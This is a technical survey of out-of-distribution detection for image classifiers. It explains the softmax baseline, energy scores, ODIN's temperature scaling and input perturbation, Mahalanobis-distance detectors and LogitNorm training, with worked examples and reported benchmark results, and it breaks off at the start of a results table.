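# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs by changing a classifier's training or its inputs, and the effect of rare classes and wrong labels

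## Why classifiers are confident on inputs unlike their training data

An image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes after training on labelled examples. It assigns every picture a class from the list, with a probability, and has no output for a picture that belongs to none of them. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) gives two cases from ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network trained on the 1,000 classes of the photo collection ImageNet-1K. Those classes include neither the photosphere, which is the visible surface of the sun, nor verdigris, the green crust that forms on copper. The network classified a picture of the photosphere as "jellyfish" and a picture of verdigris as "jigsaw puzzle", both with 99% probability.

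Hendrycks and colleagues picked these images because ResNet-50 gave confident answers to them, so the images show that the failure happens but give little evidence of how common it is. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) measured how common it is on 14 networks in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They set a cut-off on each network's confidence, and on related scores, so that 95% of pictures from the known classes passed. On average, more than 60% of pictures from unknown classes passed too. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares 56 versions of ResNet-50 that differ only in how they were trained, and finds that a version's accuracy on the known classes is a poor guide to how well it separates known from unknown classes.

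### Known and unknown inputs

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the training data and belongs to one of the training classes. It is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different distribution. In work on classifiers, OOD usually has the narrower meaning that the input belongs to none of the training classes. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for detection methods, formally defines a distribution as OOD if some regions contain nearly all of its probability and practically none of the training distribution's. Pictures of cars are OOD in this sense for a classifier of animals.

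Researchers distinguish semantic shift, in which new classes appear, from covariate shift, in which the inputs look different but their labels stay the same. Zhang and colleagues count a blurry photograph of a dog as in-distribution (ID) because it still shows a dog. Taken literally, though, their formal definition of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs would include a collection of dog photographs blurred far beyond anything in the training set. Treating such photographs as ID is practical, since the classifier should recognise a blurry dog and flag an object from a new class, such as a car. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) mentions medical imaging as an exception, where it can be right to refuse any image that departs from the training conditions, whatever it shows.

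Photographs also tend to contain more than one thing. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein therefore call a picture OOD only if no object from any training class appears in it, even in the background (*In or Out?*, 2023). They inspected 400 random pictures from each of the popular OOD test sets for ImageNet-1K and found objects from the training classes in 20.2% of those from ImageNet-O, the set that contains the photosphere and the verdigris, and in 59.5% of those from Places, a set of scenes. If a network confidently recognises a pole beside a desert road, the test counts that correct answer as an error. Error rates on such sets, probably including part of the 60% above, are therefore higher than the rate at which networks are wrongly confident.

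### Logits, softmax and the training loss

The last layer of a classifier computes one raw number per class, the logit. Write f₁, …, f_K for the logits of K classes. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

p_k = exp(f_k) / (exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K))

The largest of these probabilities is the classifier's confidence, or maximum softmax probability (MSP). Because of the exponential, confidence rises quickly as the top logit's lead over the others grows. With three classes, confidence is 91% when the top logit leads both others by 3, and 99% when it leads by 5.

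Training reduces the cross-entropy loss, which for an example of class y is −log p_y. Each step pushes the logit of the correct class up in proportion to 1 − p_y, and pushes every other logit down in proportion to its own probability. The loss approaches zero as the gap between the correct logit and the others widens, but never reaches it, so training keeps pushing the logits apart even after the network classifies every training picture correctly. Every training picture also belongs to one of the classes, so the data contains no example for which evenly spread probabilities would be the right output. *VOS* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) attributes overconfidence to the lack of such examples, and describes an object detector that had learned from driving scenes and gave a confident label to a moose, which was not among its classes.

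The softmax also discards information. It compares the classes with each other and with nothing else, since adding the same number to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor. Take the logits (10, 2, 2) and (2, −6, −6). The leading class is 8 ahead in both, and the confidence is 99.9% in both, yet the evidence for that class is much weaker in the second case. The energy score keeps the difference:

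E = −log(exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K))

The energy is about −10 for the first set of logits and about −2 for the second, and lower values indicate an input that looks ID. The logarithm of the MSP equals the energy plus the top logit. Adding the top logit cancels the overall level of the logits, so the MSP does not reflect that level. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) shows the effect on a real pair of images. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck, gave a confidence of 1.0 to a CIFAR-10 picture and 0.99 to a photographed house number, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

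Adding the same constant to every logit changes neither the softmax nor the cross-entropy loss, so it isn't obvious why the overall level of the logits should indicate whether an input is familiar. Liu and colleagues argue that training nevertheless lowers the energy of training inputs. A small gradient step on the logits does so if p_y, the probability given to the correct class, is larger than the sum of the squared class probabilities. This is true whenever the correct class has the highest probability, unless all classes are exactly tied. The energy of correctly classified training images therefore tends to fall. No term in the loss raises the energy of inputs outside the training set, and whether their energy stays higher has to be tested empirically.

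Another cause is that training favours features that tell the known classes apart, where features are the numbers to which the network reduces each picture before computing the logits. Li and colleagues give the example of a cat–dog classifier shown an airplane. If part of the airplane happens to match a feature that separates cats from dogs, the classifier will confidently output "cat" or "dog", however little the picture resembles either. They also trained a small network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Telling cats from trucks does not require features that tell cats from dogs, and the dogs' features largely overlapped with the cats'. A detector that measured distance in feature space did hardly better than guessing.

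A classifier can be highly confident even on inputs far from all its training data. Du and colleagues show this on a toy problem with three clouds of points in a plane, where a softmax classifier is most overconfident in the empty regions far from all three. For one common family of networks, it has been proved that confidence can approach 100% as inputs move farther from the training data.

### Scores, thresholds and how to measure them

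A detector computes a score for each input, accepts the input as known if the score reaches a threshold, and flags it otherwise. One can choose the threshold using only known inputs, for instance so that 95% of them pass. This matters because unknown inputs are not available in advance.

Suppose the score is confidence, and a test contains twenty known and ten unknown inputs:

| Confidence | Known inputs | Unknown inputs |
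|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 9 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 5 |

A threshold of 0.80 accepts 19 of the 20 known inputs (95%) and two of the ten unknown ones (20%). The FPR95, which is the false positive rate when 95% of known inputs are accepted, is therefore 20%, and a lower value is better. Known inputs are the positive class here, so a false positive is an unknown input that the threshold accepts.

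The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen known input scores higher than a randomly chosen unknown one, so it does not depend on a threshold. The known input scores higher in 177 of the 200 possible pairs here, which gives an AUROC of 88.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The AUPR is the area under a curve of precision (the share of accepted inputs that are known) against recall (the share of known inputs that the detector accepts) as the threshold changes. It is about 95% in the example, while guessing would give 67%. That 67% is the share of known inputs in the test, so an AUPR means little unless that share is known. If the test had a hundred unknown inputs instead of ten, spread over the same scores, the AUROC and FPR95 would not change, but the AUPR would drop to 73%.

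Published FPR95 figures aren't always comparable, because papers differ on which inputs count as positive. Zhang and colleagues treat unknown inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of known inputs that the detector flags when it catches 95% of the unknown ones. For the thirty inputs above, that would be 50% instead of 20%. The AUROC is the same under either convention.

### The softmax baseline

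*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016; presented at a conference in 2017) is the field's standard starting point. It proposes using the MSP itself as the score, with no change to the network. Hendrycks and Gimpel knew that the MSP was misleading if taken at face value. A network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. But it gave real digits higher confidence still, and the AUROC for separating digits from noise was 90%. When a CIFAR-10 network was tested on photographs of scenes, its average confidence on the scenes was 72% and the AUROC was 95%. A detector only needs in-distribution inputs to score higher than out-of-distribution ones, and in these tests they mostly did.

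The MSP is simple but still competitive. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested eleven detection methods on many networks, using a test set from which they had removed every picture containing a known object, and many of the methods did not consistently beat the MSP. The energy score does better in some settings. It cut the average FPR95 over six sets of unknown images from 51% to 33% in Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments. The average AUROC rose by only one point, from 90.9% to 91.9%, and it fell on two of the six sets.

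How well a classifier's confidence separates unknown inputs from known ones depends heavily on how similar they are. Near-OOD inputs resemble the training classes, and far-OOD inputs differ from them plainly. In *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, near-OOD sets contain new classes in a familiar style, while far-OOD sets also differ in style. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, everyday objects from other classes are near, and handwritten digits or textures are far. ImageNet-1K covers so many things that Zhang and colleagues stopped sorting test sets by meaning and called a set near if detectors did badly on it. It would therefore be circular to explain a poor result on such a set by saying that the set is near. An example from Hendrycks and Gimpel avoids this circularity. They used the confidence of a program that labels the parts of speech in newspaper text to pick out words from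 other sources. The AUROC was 80% for tweets and 61% for weblogs, whose style is closer to a newspaper's.

### Three kinds of input with low confidence

Low confidence on known inputs is also a problem, because inputs with the same score can need different responses. Suppose a wildlife camera's classifier gives its top class a probability of 55% for each of three pictures. The first shows a drone, which is not one of its classes, so the picture should be rejected. The second shows a lynx, which is one of its classes but appeared in only a handful of training pictures. Its label should be accepted if it is correct. The third shows a deer half hidden by a tree, which the classifier labels "fox", so a person should check it.

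Confidence is low for a different reason in each case. The drone may match no class well. The lynx belongs to a rare class. The training loss is an average over examples, so a class with ten pictures in ten thousand contributes a thousandth of it, and training does little to widen the gap between that class's logit and the others. The deer is an ordinary hard case, where the picture gives some support to two classes. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, treat detecting errors on known inputs as a separate task from OOD detection, and list training data with rare classes as a separate scenario.

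A detector that relies on confidence cannot reliably tell a difficult input from a known class apart from an unknown input, because confidence measures doubt about which known class is right, not whether any of them is. Li and colleagues tested detectors on ImageNet pictures that contain objects from several known classes. These pictures are clearly in-distribution, but the detectors separated them from unknown images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Hendrycks and Gimpel report that their CIFAR-10 network was on average 80% confident when it misclassified a known picture and 72% confident on unknown scenes. With handwritten digits the order was reversed, with 86% confidence on misclassified digits and 92% on unknown typeset letters, so no fixed rule about which group scores higher would have worked on both.

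A detector that is better at finding OOD inputs is not necessarily better at finding a classifier's mistakes on known classes. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, report that feature-based detectors designed for OOD inputs consistently do worse than the plain MSP at finding these mistakes. Part of the explanation is that a single confidence score leaves out much of the information in the features. In one network they study, each picture has 768 features, and at any given point small changes in 767 independent directions leave the confidence unchanged, so very different pictures can have the same score.

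The usual measures can fail to show that a detector rejects most pictures of a rare class. A threshold that accepts 95% of 10,000 known pictures rejects 500. If 200 of the 10,000 show a lynx, all 200 could be among the rejected ones without making the FPR95 worse.

### Where one can intervene

The simplest remedies leave the network unchanged and compute a better score from it, as the energy score does. These scores can use only the information in the network's features. Li and colleagues estimated this limit by fitting a linear separator to the features of images from known and unknown classes, using labels that marked which were which. Even with features from a very large network trained on internet-scale data, the separator's AUROC was more than five points short of perfect on a hard set of unknown classes. A non-linear separator might close some of that gap, but real detectors do not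 have those labels, and the best ones scored lower than the linear separator.

One can instead change the input before scoring it. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) introduced ODIN, which makes a small, calculated change to the pixels and flattens the softmax so that the scores of known and unknown images are further apart.

Another option is to change the loss or the output layer. Cross-entropy always favours larger gaps between logits, so a network can reduce its loss merely by scaling all its logits up. Yang and colleagues describe a method called LogitNorm that prevents this by holding the length of the logit vector constant during training.

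The last option is to change the training data by adding examples that ordinary training lacks. Outlier Exposure adds pictures from outside the known classes and trains the network towards equal probabilities on them. Du and colleagues avoid collecting such pictures by generating artificial outliers in feature space, at the sparse edges of the known classes. Yang and colleagues judge that training on collected outliers can give much better detection than the alternatives, but warn that performance depends heavily on how closely those outliers resemble the unknown inputs the classifier later receives.

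## Perturbing the input before scoring it

Shiyu Liang, Yixuan Li and R. Srikant introduced ODIN ("out-of-distribution detector for neural networks") in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. The method leaves a trained classifier unchanged and computes a new confidence score from it. It divides the logits by a large number, the temperature, and shifts every pixel of the picture slightly in the direction that raises the classifier's top probability. The shift helps if it raises the scores of known pictures more than those of unknown ones, even when the classifier is already too confident about the unknown ones.

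### The steps of ODIN

For a picture x and a classifier with N classes, the network first computes the logits f₁, …, f_N. ODIN divides them by the temperature T and applies the softmax:

S_i(x; T) = exp(f_i / T) / (exp(f₁ / T) + … + exp(f_N / T))

The largest of these values, S(x; T), is the score. With T = 1 it equals the MSP.

ODIN then computes the gradient of log S with respect to the pixels, which gives, for each pixel value, how fast log S changes as that value rises. It moves every pixel value by the same small amount ε, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative:

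x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ log S(x; T))

ODIN runs the network a second time, on the altered picture x̃, and computes S(x̃; T) from the new logits. It accepts the picture as known if this score exceeds the threshold.

ODIN uses the altered picture only to decide whether to accept or flag the input. The class label still comes from the original picture, so the classifier's accuracy on the known classes does not change.

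The pixel shift comes from research on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. An attacker shifts the pixels to lower the probability of the correct class, so the attacker has to know which class is correct. ODIN instead shifts them to raise the probability of the class the network already predicts, so it needs no label.

### Why a high temperature helps

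Write Δ_i for the gap between the top logit and the logit of another class i. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by its largest term gives

S = 1 / (1 + sum of exp(−Δ_i / T) over the other classes)

At T = 1, a class that trails by 2 adds 0.135 to the sum, and a class that trails by 8 adds 0.0003. The MSP therefore depends almost entirely on the closest rivals of the top class. At a high temperature every class counts. When T is much larger than the gaps, exp(−Δ/T) is close to 1 − Δ/T + Δ²/(2T²), and adding up these terms gives

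S ≈ 1 / (N − ((N − 1)/T) · (U₁ − U₂/(2T)))

Here U₁ is the mean of the gaps and U₂ is the mean of their squares. The score rises with U₁ and falls with U₂.

Liang and colleagues measured both quantities on DenseNet, an image-recognition network, after training it on CIFAR-10. Known pictures tended to have a larger U₁ than unknown ones, which helps detection. But among pictures with the same U₁, the known ones tended to have a larger U₂, which lowers their scores and hurts detection. U₂ equals the square of U₁ plus the variance of the gaps, so a larger U₂ at the same U₁ means that the gaps are more uneven. The gaps are probably more uneven for known pictures because some known classes resemble each other and others do not. For a picture of a dog, the logit for "cat" is close to that for "dog", while the logit for "truck" is much lower. In an unknown picture that Liang and colleagues examined,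 one logit was large and the rest lay close together. Raising the temperature shrinks the term with U₂, so the order of the scores depends on U₁.

A made-up example with four classes shows the effect:

| | Dog-like pattern | Unknown-like pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 9, 5, 1, −3 | 9, 2, 2, 2 |
| Gaps to the top logit | 4, 8, 12 | 7, 7, 7 |
| U₁ | 8 | 7 |
| U₂ | 74.7 | 49 |
| Score at T = 1 | 0.982 | 0.997 |
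| Score at T = 1,000 | 0.25150 | 0.25131 |

The MSP ranks the unknown-like pattern higher because its largest logit exceeds the second largest by 7, compared with 4 for the dog-like pattern. The order reverses at a temperature of just over 5. At 1,000, both scores are close to 0.25, the value for four equal probabilities, and no longer indicate how likely the label is to be right. The scores differ only slightly, but a detector can still use them because it relies only on their order.

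Raising the temperature further soon stops helping. Liang and colleagues proved that the detection error approaches a constant as T goes to infinity, because U₁ alone then determines the ranking. In their experiments, little changed above T of about 100. Adding the same number to every logit does not change U₁, so a high temperature does not recover the overall level of the logits, which the energy score keeps.

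### Why the pixel shift helps

Suppose a picture has just three pixel values and the gradient of log S is (0.5, −0.2, 0.1). ODIN raises the first and third values by ε and lowers the second by ε. To a first approximation, log S changes by 0.5ε + 0.2ε + 0.1ε = 0.8ε. Each pixel contributes the size of its gradient, whatever the sign, so in general

log S(x̃; T) ≈ log S(x; T) + ε · ‖∇ log S(x; T)‖₁

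where the 1-norm ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values. A picture gains more from the shift if its score is more sensitive to the pixels.

At a high temperature, log S is nearly a constant plus a multiple of U₁, so shifting the input effectively increases the mean gap between the top logit and the others. Dividing the logits by 1,000 makes the gradient very small but does not weaken the shift, because ODIN uses only the gradient's sign.

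Liang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 pictures tended to have larger gradient norms than most of the unknown pictures, even among pictures with the same score. When a known and an unknown picture start with the same score, the perturbation therefore tends to raise the known picture's score more. The benefit depends on this pattern, which the derivation doesn't guarantee for other networks or other unknown pictures.

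The step also has to be small, because the gradient describes how the score behaves close to the original picture. With a larger step, terms in ε² and higher powers matter too, and the gain is no longer proportional to the gradient norm. In the experiments, detection got worse when ε was very large.

### Results on small pictures

Liang and colleagues trained their networks on CIFAR-10, on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, and on CIFAR-80, a random 80 of those 100 classes. The remaining 20 classes, CIFAR-20, then served as unknown. Other unknown pictures came from TinyImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, either shrunk to the size of CIFAR pictures or cropped to a patch of that size. The figures below are for DenseNet:

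| Known classes | Unknown pictures | FPR95 with the MSP | FPR95 with ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 34.7% | 4.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 57.1% | 47.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Random (Gaussian) noise | 95.4% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 67.8% | 17.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, resized | 82.2% | 44.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 81.8% | 81.4% |
| CIFAR-80 | CIFAR-20 | 84.1% | 81.1% |

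ODIN removes most of the errors on noise and cropped patches, but almost none when the unknown pictures are of the same kind as the known ones and differ only in class. A cropped patch often shows only a piece of texture or background, while a shrunken picture keeps its composition and looks more like a CIFAR picture. Cropped TinyImageNet is also farther from CIFAR-100 than resized TinyImageNet is on a statistical measure of the distance between collections of pictures (0.41 versus 0.09). CIFAR-20 is only 0.06 from CIFAR-80.

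New classes may be so hard to detect because their logits can be very similar to those of a known class, and rescaling cannot separate pictures whose logits barely differ. Liang and colleagues compared DenseNet's logits for one picture of an apple, a known class, and one of a red pepper, a new class. The two sets were very similar, and in both the second and third highest logits were close to the highest.

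The size of the gain also depends on the network. On CIFAR-10 against cropped TinyImageNet, a Wide ResNet improved from 38.9% to 23.4%, much less than DenseNet did, even though it classified CIFAR-10 slightly more accurately.

ODIN's score still partly measures how hard a known picture is to classify. When the threshold was set to accept 80% of the known pictures, which came from the CIFAR-10 test set, DenseNet correctly labelled about 98.5% of the accepted pictures and about 82% of the rejected ones.

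### Tuning on the unknown pictures

Before each test, Liang and colleagues set aside 1,000 pictures from the unknown test set. They tried ten temperatures from 1 to 1,000 and 21 step sizes from 0 to 0.004, and kept the combination with the lowest FPR95 on those pictures. The MSP has no settings to tune, so this gave ODIN an advantage over it. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) object that such tuning is often impossible, because nobody knows in advance what the unknown inputs will be. In *Generalized ODIN*, Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020) add that there are usually too many kinds of possible unknown images for a sample to cover, so the choice of sample can bias the detector.

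Liang and colleagues reply that the choice of tuning pictures hardly matters. They tuned ODIN on each of seven unknown sets in turn and tested every version on all seven. For DenseNet, the FPR95 on resized TinyImageNet was 7.5% with six of the seven tuning sets, including two of random noise. It rose to 14.9% when the tuning pictures were crops from LSUN, a collection of scenes, which was still below the MSP's 40.7%. For the Wide ResNet, the FPR95 on the same test set ranged from 25.5% to 32.9%, compared with 45.6% for the MSP.

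This answers the objection only in part. All these swaps used CIFAR-10 classifiers, and the seven sets did not include CIFAR-100, the hardest unknown set for such a classifier in the table above. The best settings varied more across the other experiments. With the LSUN crops as unknown pictures, the best step for DenseNet was 0 (no pixel shift) when the known classes were CIFAR-10 and 0.0038 when they were CIFAR-100. For CIFAR-80 against CIFAR-20, even with 1,000 examples of the unknown classes to learn from, the search found nothing better than a temperature of 1 and a step of 0.0002, the smallest above zero on the grid, which leave the MSP almost unchanged.

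### Choosing the step from known pictures alone

Hsu and colleagues replace the search with a rule that needs no unknown pictures. They fix the temperature at 1,000, since its exact value matters little once it is high. They then shift a validation set of known pictures by each of six step sizes, from 0.0025 to 0.08, and pick the step that gives the highest total score:

ε* = the ε that maximises the sum of S(x̃) over the known validation pictures

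Because the grid is coarse and may overshoot the best value, they suggest halving the result. The rule needs no class labels and produces a single step for all unknown inputs. (Generalized ODIN also changes the network's output layer, which means training the network with that layer in place.)

The reasoning is that the shift affects known pictures more strongly than unknown ones, so a step that raises the known pictures' scores a lot should create a gap between the two groups' scores. But the rule does not measure that gap, so a step that raised both groups' scores equally would satisfy it just as well.

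Hsu and colleagues compared ODIN under this rule with figures for the tuned version, which they took from Lee and colleagues. With DenseNet and resized TinyImageNet, the FPR95 was as follows:

| Known classes | MSP | ODIN, tuned on unknown pictures | ODIN, step from known pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 52.6% | 7.6% | 48.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.7% | 57.4% | 40.6% |

On CIFAR-10, ODIN lost nearly all of its advantage over the MSP without the tuning. Its results also varied widely between three training runs, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. On CIFAR-100, the untuned version did better than the tuned one. Tuning alone should not make ODIN worse, so some of the difference probably comes from the two groups having trained separate copies of the network. The comparison is too rough to measure the benefit of tuning, but the CIFAR-10 result makes it doubtful that ODIN works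 equally well without it.

A second experiment tested new classes and new styles separately. DomainNet contains 345 classes of objects, each in several styles, such as photographs, sketches and quick drawings. Hsu and colleagues trained a network on photographs of about half the classes and applied ODIN with the step from their rule. ODIN detected quick drawings of the known classes better than the MSP did, with an AUROC of 96.4% against 78.8%, but it detected photographs of the other classes worse, with 69.9% against 75.1%. If OOD means "belongs to none of the training classes", only the photographs of the other classes should be flagged, and ODIN made those harder to detect.

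### The same shift with a distance score

The pixel shift works with any score that has a gradient. Lee and colleagues combine it with a score based on distance in feature space. From the training pictures they compute the mean feature vector μ_c of each class c and one covariance matrix Σ for all classes, which describes how widely features spread around the class means in each direction. With h(x) for the features of picture x, the score is

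M(x) = the largest value, over all classes c, of −(h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

The expression after the minus sign is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where the features of known pictures vary little. M(x) is high when the picture's features lie close to at least one class mean. Before computing the final score, the detector changes every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises M, which brings the picture's features closer to the nearest class mean.

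Lee and colleagues measured the effect of the shift separately, using a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with house numbers as the unknown pictures. The distance score from the last layer had an FPR95 of 45.5%, and the shift reduced it to 7.7%. Combining distances from several layers gave 8.6% without the shift and 3.6% with it. The MSP's FPR95 was 67.5% and ODIN's was 13.5%, so in this test the distance score beat ODIN only with the pixel shift, the extra layers, or both.

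The detector has more settings to tune than ODIN because it also needs a weight for each layer's distance. Lee and colleagues report that they could choose the settings from training data alone without losing performance. Hsu and colleagues got weaker results when they weighted all layers equally and chose the step size by their own rule. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes and house numbers as the unknown pictures, their version had an FPR95 of 56.7%, compared with 17.5% for the version tuned on unknown pictures. On DomainNet photographs of new classes, its AUROC was 53.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

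### Shifting only some of the pixels

*Going Beyond Conventional OOD Detection* (Regmi, 2024) proposes a variant called I-ODIN, which shifts only the pixels with the largest gradients. The idea is that these pixels show the object, while pixels with small gradients mostly show the background. This definition comes from the appendix; the main text describes a shift to a single colour channel.

I-ODIN had a higher average AUROC than ODIN in seven of Regmi's eight comparisons. With a CIFAR-10 classifier and near-OOD images, I-ODIN reached 87.9% and ODIN 82.9%. With an ImageNet-1K classifier the difference was smaller, with I-ODIN at 76.5% and ODIN at 74.8%.

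I-ODIN often beats ODIN, probably because it changes the picture less rather than because it targets the change better. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, I-ODIN and the plain MSP both had an average AUROC of 88.8%, while ODIN had 87.3%. On CIFAR-100, I-ODIN had an AUROC of 80.7%, the same as the largest logit when the pixels weren't changed at all.

The mask can remove the benefit of the full shift. Regmi also tested Waterbirds, a set of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, with empty backgrounds as the unknown pictures. ODIN had an AUROC of 84.9%, while I-ODIN and the MSP both had 77.2%. But ODIN's FPR95 was 100%, so its better average ranking would have been of no use at that threshold.

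### A test on skin images

*Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermatology Using Input Perturbation and Subset Scanning* (Kim, Tadesse and colleagues, 2021) applied ODIN to a skin disease classifier trained on close-up images from a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin. One group of unknown images came from ordinary cameras and phones. Another showed two diseases that Kim and colleagues had left out of the training data, dermatofibroma and vascular lesions.

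Kim and colleagues tuned ODIN on one group and tested it on the other, which is closer to real use than tuning and testing on the same source. For the camera images, the chosen step was 0, so only the temperature changed, and the AUROC went from 74.4% with the MSP to 74.5%. For the new diseases, ODIN lowered the AUROC from 80.9% to 72.3% on dermatofibroma and from 73.2% to 65.3% on vascular lesions. They suggest that the shift blurs the features that distinguish one disease from another. But the step was only 0.0002, and the temperature had also changed to 5, so the temperature may have caused some or all of the drop.

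Their own method uses a much larger shift and looks for unusual activity in the network's inner layers. They chose a step of 0.2 and a temperature of 2 because these gave the softmax score an AUROC of 50%, no better than guessing. For each unit in a layer, the method compares the unit's activation with its activations on known images, and it searches for the group of units that together deviate most. The sum over eight layers gave an AUROC of 91.0% on the camera images, but only 47.6% and 40.4% on the two new diseases, worse than guessing. The large shift evidently brought out differences in how the images were taken, which do not help to recognise a new disease in images from the same kind of instrument.

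Kim and colleagues also split the unknown images by skin tone. In 13 of 18 comparisons, the detectors identified unknown images more easily when they showed dark skin, perhaps because the training data contained few such images. For the new diseases, the dark-skin groups had only nine or ten images each, too few to support a conclusion. The split covers only unknown images, so it doesn't show whether the detectors also flag known diseases more often on dark skin, which would be more worrying.

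### Computing cost

The MSP needs one forward pass through the network per picture. A high temperature adds almost no computation, because it only rescales logits that the network has already computed. The pixel shift adds a backward pass to obtain the gradient and a second forward pass to score the altered picture. A backward pass that computes gradients only for the pixels takes about as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so ODIN needs roughly three times the computation of the MSP. It also needs more memory, because the network has to keep its intermediate results for the backward pass. I-ODIN doesn't reduce the computation or the memory, because it computes the full gradient before deciding which pixels to shift.

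The multi-layer version of Lee and colleagues' detector takes even more computation, because it computes a separate shift for each layer and so needs a backward pass and an altered picture for each one. With five layers spaced evenly through the network, that comes to about seven full passes per picture.

All these methods also need access to the network's internals to compute the gradient. Someone who can only send pictures to a classifier and read its probabilities cannot compute the pixel shift directly. They can still use a high temperature, because the logarithms of the probabilities equal the logits up to a constant.

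## Changing the loss or the output layer without outlier data

Some methods change a classifier's training without new images by altering the loss so that it stops rewarding ever higher confidence. Others add an output meant to measure how familiar or reliable an input is. The network sees no out-of-distribution images during training, so the scores from both kinds of method depend on how it generalises from the images it was trained on.

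### LogitNorm

Suppose a classifier with two classes outputs the logits (2, 0) and the first class is correct. The cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e⁻²) = 0.127. If both logits double to (4, 0), the prediction stays the same, but the loss falls to 0.018 and the confidence rises from 88% to 98%.

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, treat the logits as a vector with a direction and a length ‖f‖, the square root of the sum of the squared logits. Once a training picture is classified correctly, lengthening the vector without changing its direction still lowers the cross-entropy loss, because the classifier gives the same answer with more confidence. As they trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, the average length grew both for CIFAR-10 pictures and for photographs of house numbers, which were not in the training set.

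Their method, LogitNorm, divides the logits by their length before computing the loss:

L = −log [ exp(f_y / (τ‖f‖)) / (exp(f₁ / (τ‖f‖)) + … + exp(f_K / (τ‖f‖))) ]

The temperature τ is a constant chosen before training. The vector that enters the softmax always has length 1/τ, so with τ = 0.5 the logits (2, 0) and (4, 0) both give a loss of 0.127. Training can lower the loss only by changing the vector's direction. Logits in the direction of (1, −1), for example, give a loss of 0.057.

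The temperature τ has to be small. With ten classes and τ = 1, the training confidence cannot exceed 24% even if the logit vector points in the ideal direction, and the loss cannot fall below 1.42. Wei and colleagues prove a looser lower bound on the loss, log(1 + (K − 1)e^(−2/τ)), which is 0.80 here, and argue that a high minimum makes the network hard to train. For CIFAR-10 they used τ = 0.04, which gives a logit vector of length 25 and a minimum loss of practically zero. They tuned τ using random noise in place of unknown pictures.

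LogitNorm normalises the logits only during training. At test time the MSP comes from the raw logits, whose lengths can differ from picture to picture. Wei and colleagues measured these lengths on CIFAR-10 pictures and house numbers, and compared LogitNorm with a more obvious remedy, which adds a penalty on the length to ordinary cross-entropy:

| Training loss | Average length, CIFAR-10 | Average length, house numbers | FPR95, average of six unknown sets |
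|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 12.80 | 10.91 | 49.5% |
| Cross-entropy with a length penalty | 1.90 | 1.74 | 57.6% |
| LogitNorm | 1.48 | 0.49 | 15.7% |

The penalty shortened the logits of known and unknown pictures almost equally, and detection got worse, so short logits alone are not enough to improve detection. With LogitNorm, the logits of known pictures were three times as long as those of house numbers, compared with 1.2 times under cross-entropy. The argument about the loss explains why training stops favoring long logits, but not why the logits of unknown pictures stay so much shorter.

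The six unknown sets contained textures, house numbers and scenes. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, LogitNorm reduced the average FPR95 from 79.8% to 58.5%. The gain varied widely between unknown sets. FPR95 fell from 67.9% to 13.9% on crops of LSUN scenes, but only from 81.1% to 80.2% on Places. Accuracy on the known classes hardly changed on either CIFAR set.

The energy score achieves some of this improvement without retraining. On the ordinary cross-entropy network, its average FPR95 was 26.8% on CIFAR-10 and 70.9% on CIFAR-100. Compared with that score, LogitNorm with the MSP lowers the average FPR95 by about 11 and 12 percentage points, instead of 34 and 21.

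LogitNorm also makes the raw confidence far too low. With ten classes, a logit vector of length 1.48 allows a confidence of at most 35%, although the network classifies about 95% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. The expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 67% for LogitNorm and 3.2% for cross-entropy. After Wei and colleagues rescaled the logits with a temperature fitted on held-out data, the error fell to 0.4% for LogitNorm and 0.7% for cross-entropy. LogitNorm's confidence therefore needs this rescaling before it can be read as a probability.

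### LogitNorm on unknown classes that resemble the known ones

Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, tested LogitNorm on OpenOOD's near-OOD and far-OOD sets and propose a modified version, ELogitNorm. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet. All figures are AUROCs with the MSP as the score:

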